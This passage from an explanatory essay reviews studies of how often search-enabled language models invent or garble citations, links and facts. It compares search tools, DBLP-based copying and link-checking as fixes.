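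Models were less accurate on recent papers than on much-cited ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from this that models rely heavily on memory even when they search. I find this only partly convincing, because new papers are also harder to find. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although its cutoff of October 2024 precedes both. The researchers attribute that difference to search indexes lagging behind. Gemini's accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 83.4% between much-cited and recent papers, while Claude's fell from 93.4% to 54.7%. Gemini is unlikely to have memorised the recent papers either, so better search results probably account for much of its lead. The study didn't test the models without search, so it can't show how many errors search prevented.

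### Why GhostCite found no benefit

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GhostCite*, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of titles that matched no real publication ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on search made no consistent difference. On average, 52.7% of references were invalid without it and 54.8% with it. The rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 75.8% to 68.1% for Baidu's ERNIE, but changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models.

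The search may never have run. Xu and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models, and used its settings to turn on search and step-by-step reasoning together. They warn that these settings may not activate the developers' own search tools. Microsoft's Phi-4 had nearly the same share of invalid references in both conditions, 87.47% and 87.48%, though adding search results to the prompt should have changed its reference list for better or worse. Across both conditions, 98.75% of the references dated 2025 were invalid, although a working search would have found plenty of real papers from that year. GPT-5's decline could just as easily be due to the reasoning setting as to search.

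Even with a working search, the task would have been harder than in the BibTeX study. The model had no title to look up, and the prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty list. A model asked for 10 that found only seven good papers had to come up with three more. The scoring was more lenient in one respect, because Xu and colleagues checked only titles, so a real paper with invented authors passed. *GhostCite* is therefore good evidence that models invent references to fill a quota, but weak evidence about whether search prevents this.

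### How an error gets past a search

To correct an answer, a model has to decide to search, write a query that finds the right page, choose a reliable source and include the correct answer in its response. Kale reports enough figures to estimate where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on the 288 changed facts. The examples come from the whole study.

| What happened | Questions (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|
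| Right answer | 171 | – |
| No search | 26 | – |
| Poor query | 36 | Searching "OKF CEO" to find who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016 |
| Poor source | 44 | Using a 1975 article to name Mozambique's president in 1996 |
| Right information, wrong answer | 12 | Answering "Tokyo" for the latest Summer Olympics from a page that lists Paris 2024 |

The missed searches are surprising because these questions asked about the present. Each of the four models skipped the search on 6–13% of them and got all of those wrong. A question with no hint of time gives a model even less indication that it needs to search. Without a search, a model can make errors like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

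Models differ widely in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Amani and colleagues swapped the developer's instructions between OpenAI models to test whether the instructions explain such differences. With GPT-5.3's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. GPT-5.3 never searched on more than 169, whichever instructions it had. Most of the difference between GPT-5.3 and o4-mini must therefore come from the models rather than the instructions.

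Better retrieval fixes many of the failures caused by poor queries and sources. Kale replaced the built-in tool with a single Google search, had the same model summarise the top two results, and put the summary in the prompt. Haiku's accuracy on changed facts rose from 60.8% to 85.3%, and the other three models reached 88–91%. Unlike the built-in tool, the new procedure always searched, but this accounts for only about nine points of Haiku's improvement.

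It is much harder to show that a model found the right record and then filled a field from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch describe this as common. In 65% of the faulty entries only one or two fields were wrong, so the model had evidently identified the paper. But the developers' search tools don't show where a field came from, so a wrong page number could have been remembered, invented or copied accurately from a web page that had it wrong.

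Amani and colleagues checked each claim in an answer against the pages the search had returned. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of them. For ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the citation beside them. This fits the idea that models add details of their own. However, false claims are less likely to have support on any page, so a gap of this kind would appear whether or not the models had invented them.

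Web addresses give clearer evidence of invention. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links cited by ten models and research agents with search. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy. If those links had come from an outdated search index, some should have been archived, so the models probably made up the addresses.

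The archive misses many real pages, though, so some of these links may once have worked. Amani and colleagues used the same categories on newer systems and classed only 1–2% of links as invented. Some of those had come from the search results, which suggests the method mislabels a few real pages.

### Letting software copy the record

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a tool that lets a model find papers in DBLP, a large database of computer science publications, without writing the citations itself. The model interprets the user's description, searches DBLP and picks a paper. It then passes on only the paper's DBLP key and a short label for citing it. Software downloads the entry, inserts the label and writes the result to a file, so the model can't misspell the names or change the numbers.

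Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times.

| Outcome | Web search only | DBLP search, model types the entry | DBLP search, software copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
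| Missing fields or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False values | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Copying references from DBLP eliminated every error that arises after the model chooses a paper, but the model can still choose the wrong paper and get a flawless reference to it. DBLP also supplied the answer key, so the test could not detect mistakes in DBLP's records.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried a compromise in which their tool, clibib, fetches the record from data deposited by publishers, but the model still writes the entry. When GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while searching, their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the correct fields became wrong. In a second version, the software fetched the record separately and the model used it to revise its earlier entry. Across all three models tested, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9%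 to 78.3%, while only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

The researchers attribute the gain to separating searching from revising. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the software in the second version looked up each paper by an address or DOI from the researchers' own data, while the models in the first version had to find the papers themselves. A user who has only a title can expect a smaller gain.

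Checking a reference after the model has written it also works, if the model acts on the result. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Software that deleted the flagged links automatically would not depend on the model to act on the results.

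### Pattern completion without a cutoff

The highly cited papers in the BibTeX study all appeared by 2022, well before the three models' cutoffs, and the models could nearly always search for them. Even so, 32–40% of each model's entries for these papers contained an error. The models' cutoffs can't explain these errors, though many were omissions rather than inventions.

In Szeider's tests, when Claude typed entries from DBLP search results, it often left out DOIs, volumes or page numbers but never entered a false value. With ordinary web search, it entered false values in about seven of every 104 entries. Some were plausible page numbers that it made up to fill the BibTeX field when it couldn't find the real ones, much as GPT-4.1 did in its invented marketing reference. This suggests that pattern completion can produce an invention where the context leaves a gap. A gap doesn't always lead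 to an invention, because the DBLP results may also have lacked volumes and page numbers, and Claude left those fields out. Gaps can come from the training cutoff, an obscure paper or an incomplete web page. Search reduces the number of gaps but doesn't remove the model's tendency to fill them with inventions.

Models sometimes seem to follow a learned pattern even when the search has supplied the information they need. Claude changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", which Szeider describes as correcting an unfamiliar name to a common one. The answer "Tokyo", given from a page listing Paris, looks like a similar error. Such cases seem to be a small minority, since Kale attributes only 11–17% of failed searches to misused information for the three models whose figures add up. That category also includes misreading, so the share in which a learned pattern overrode the page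 must be smaller.
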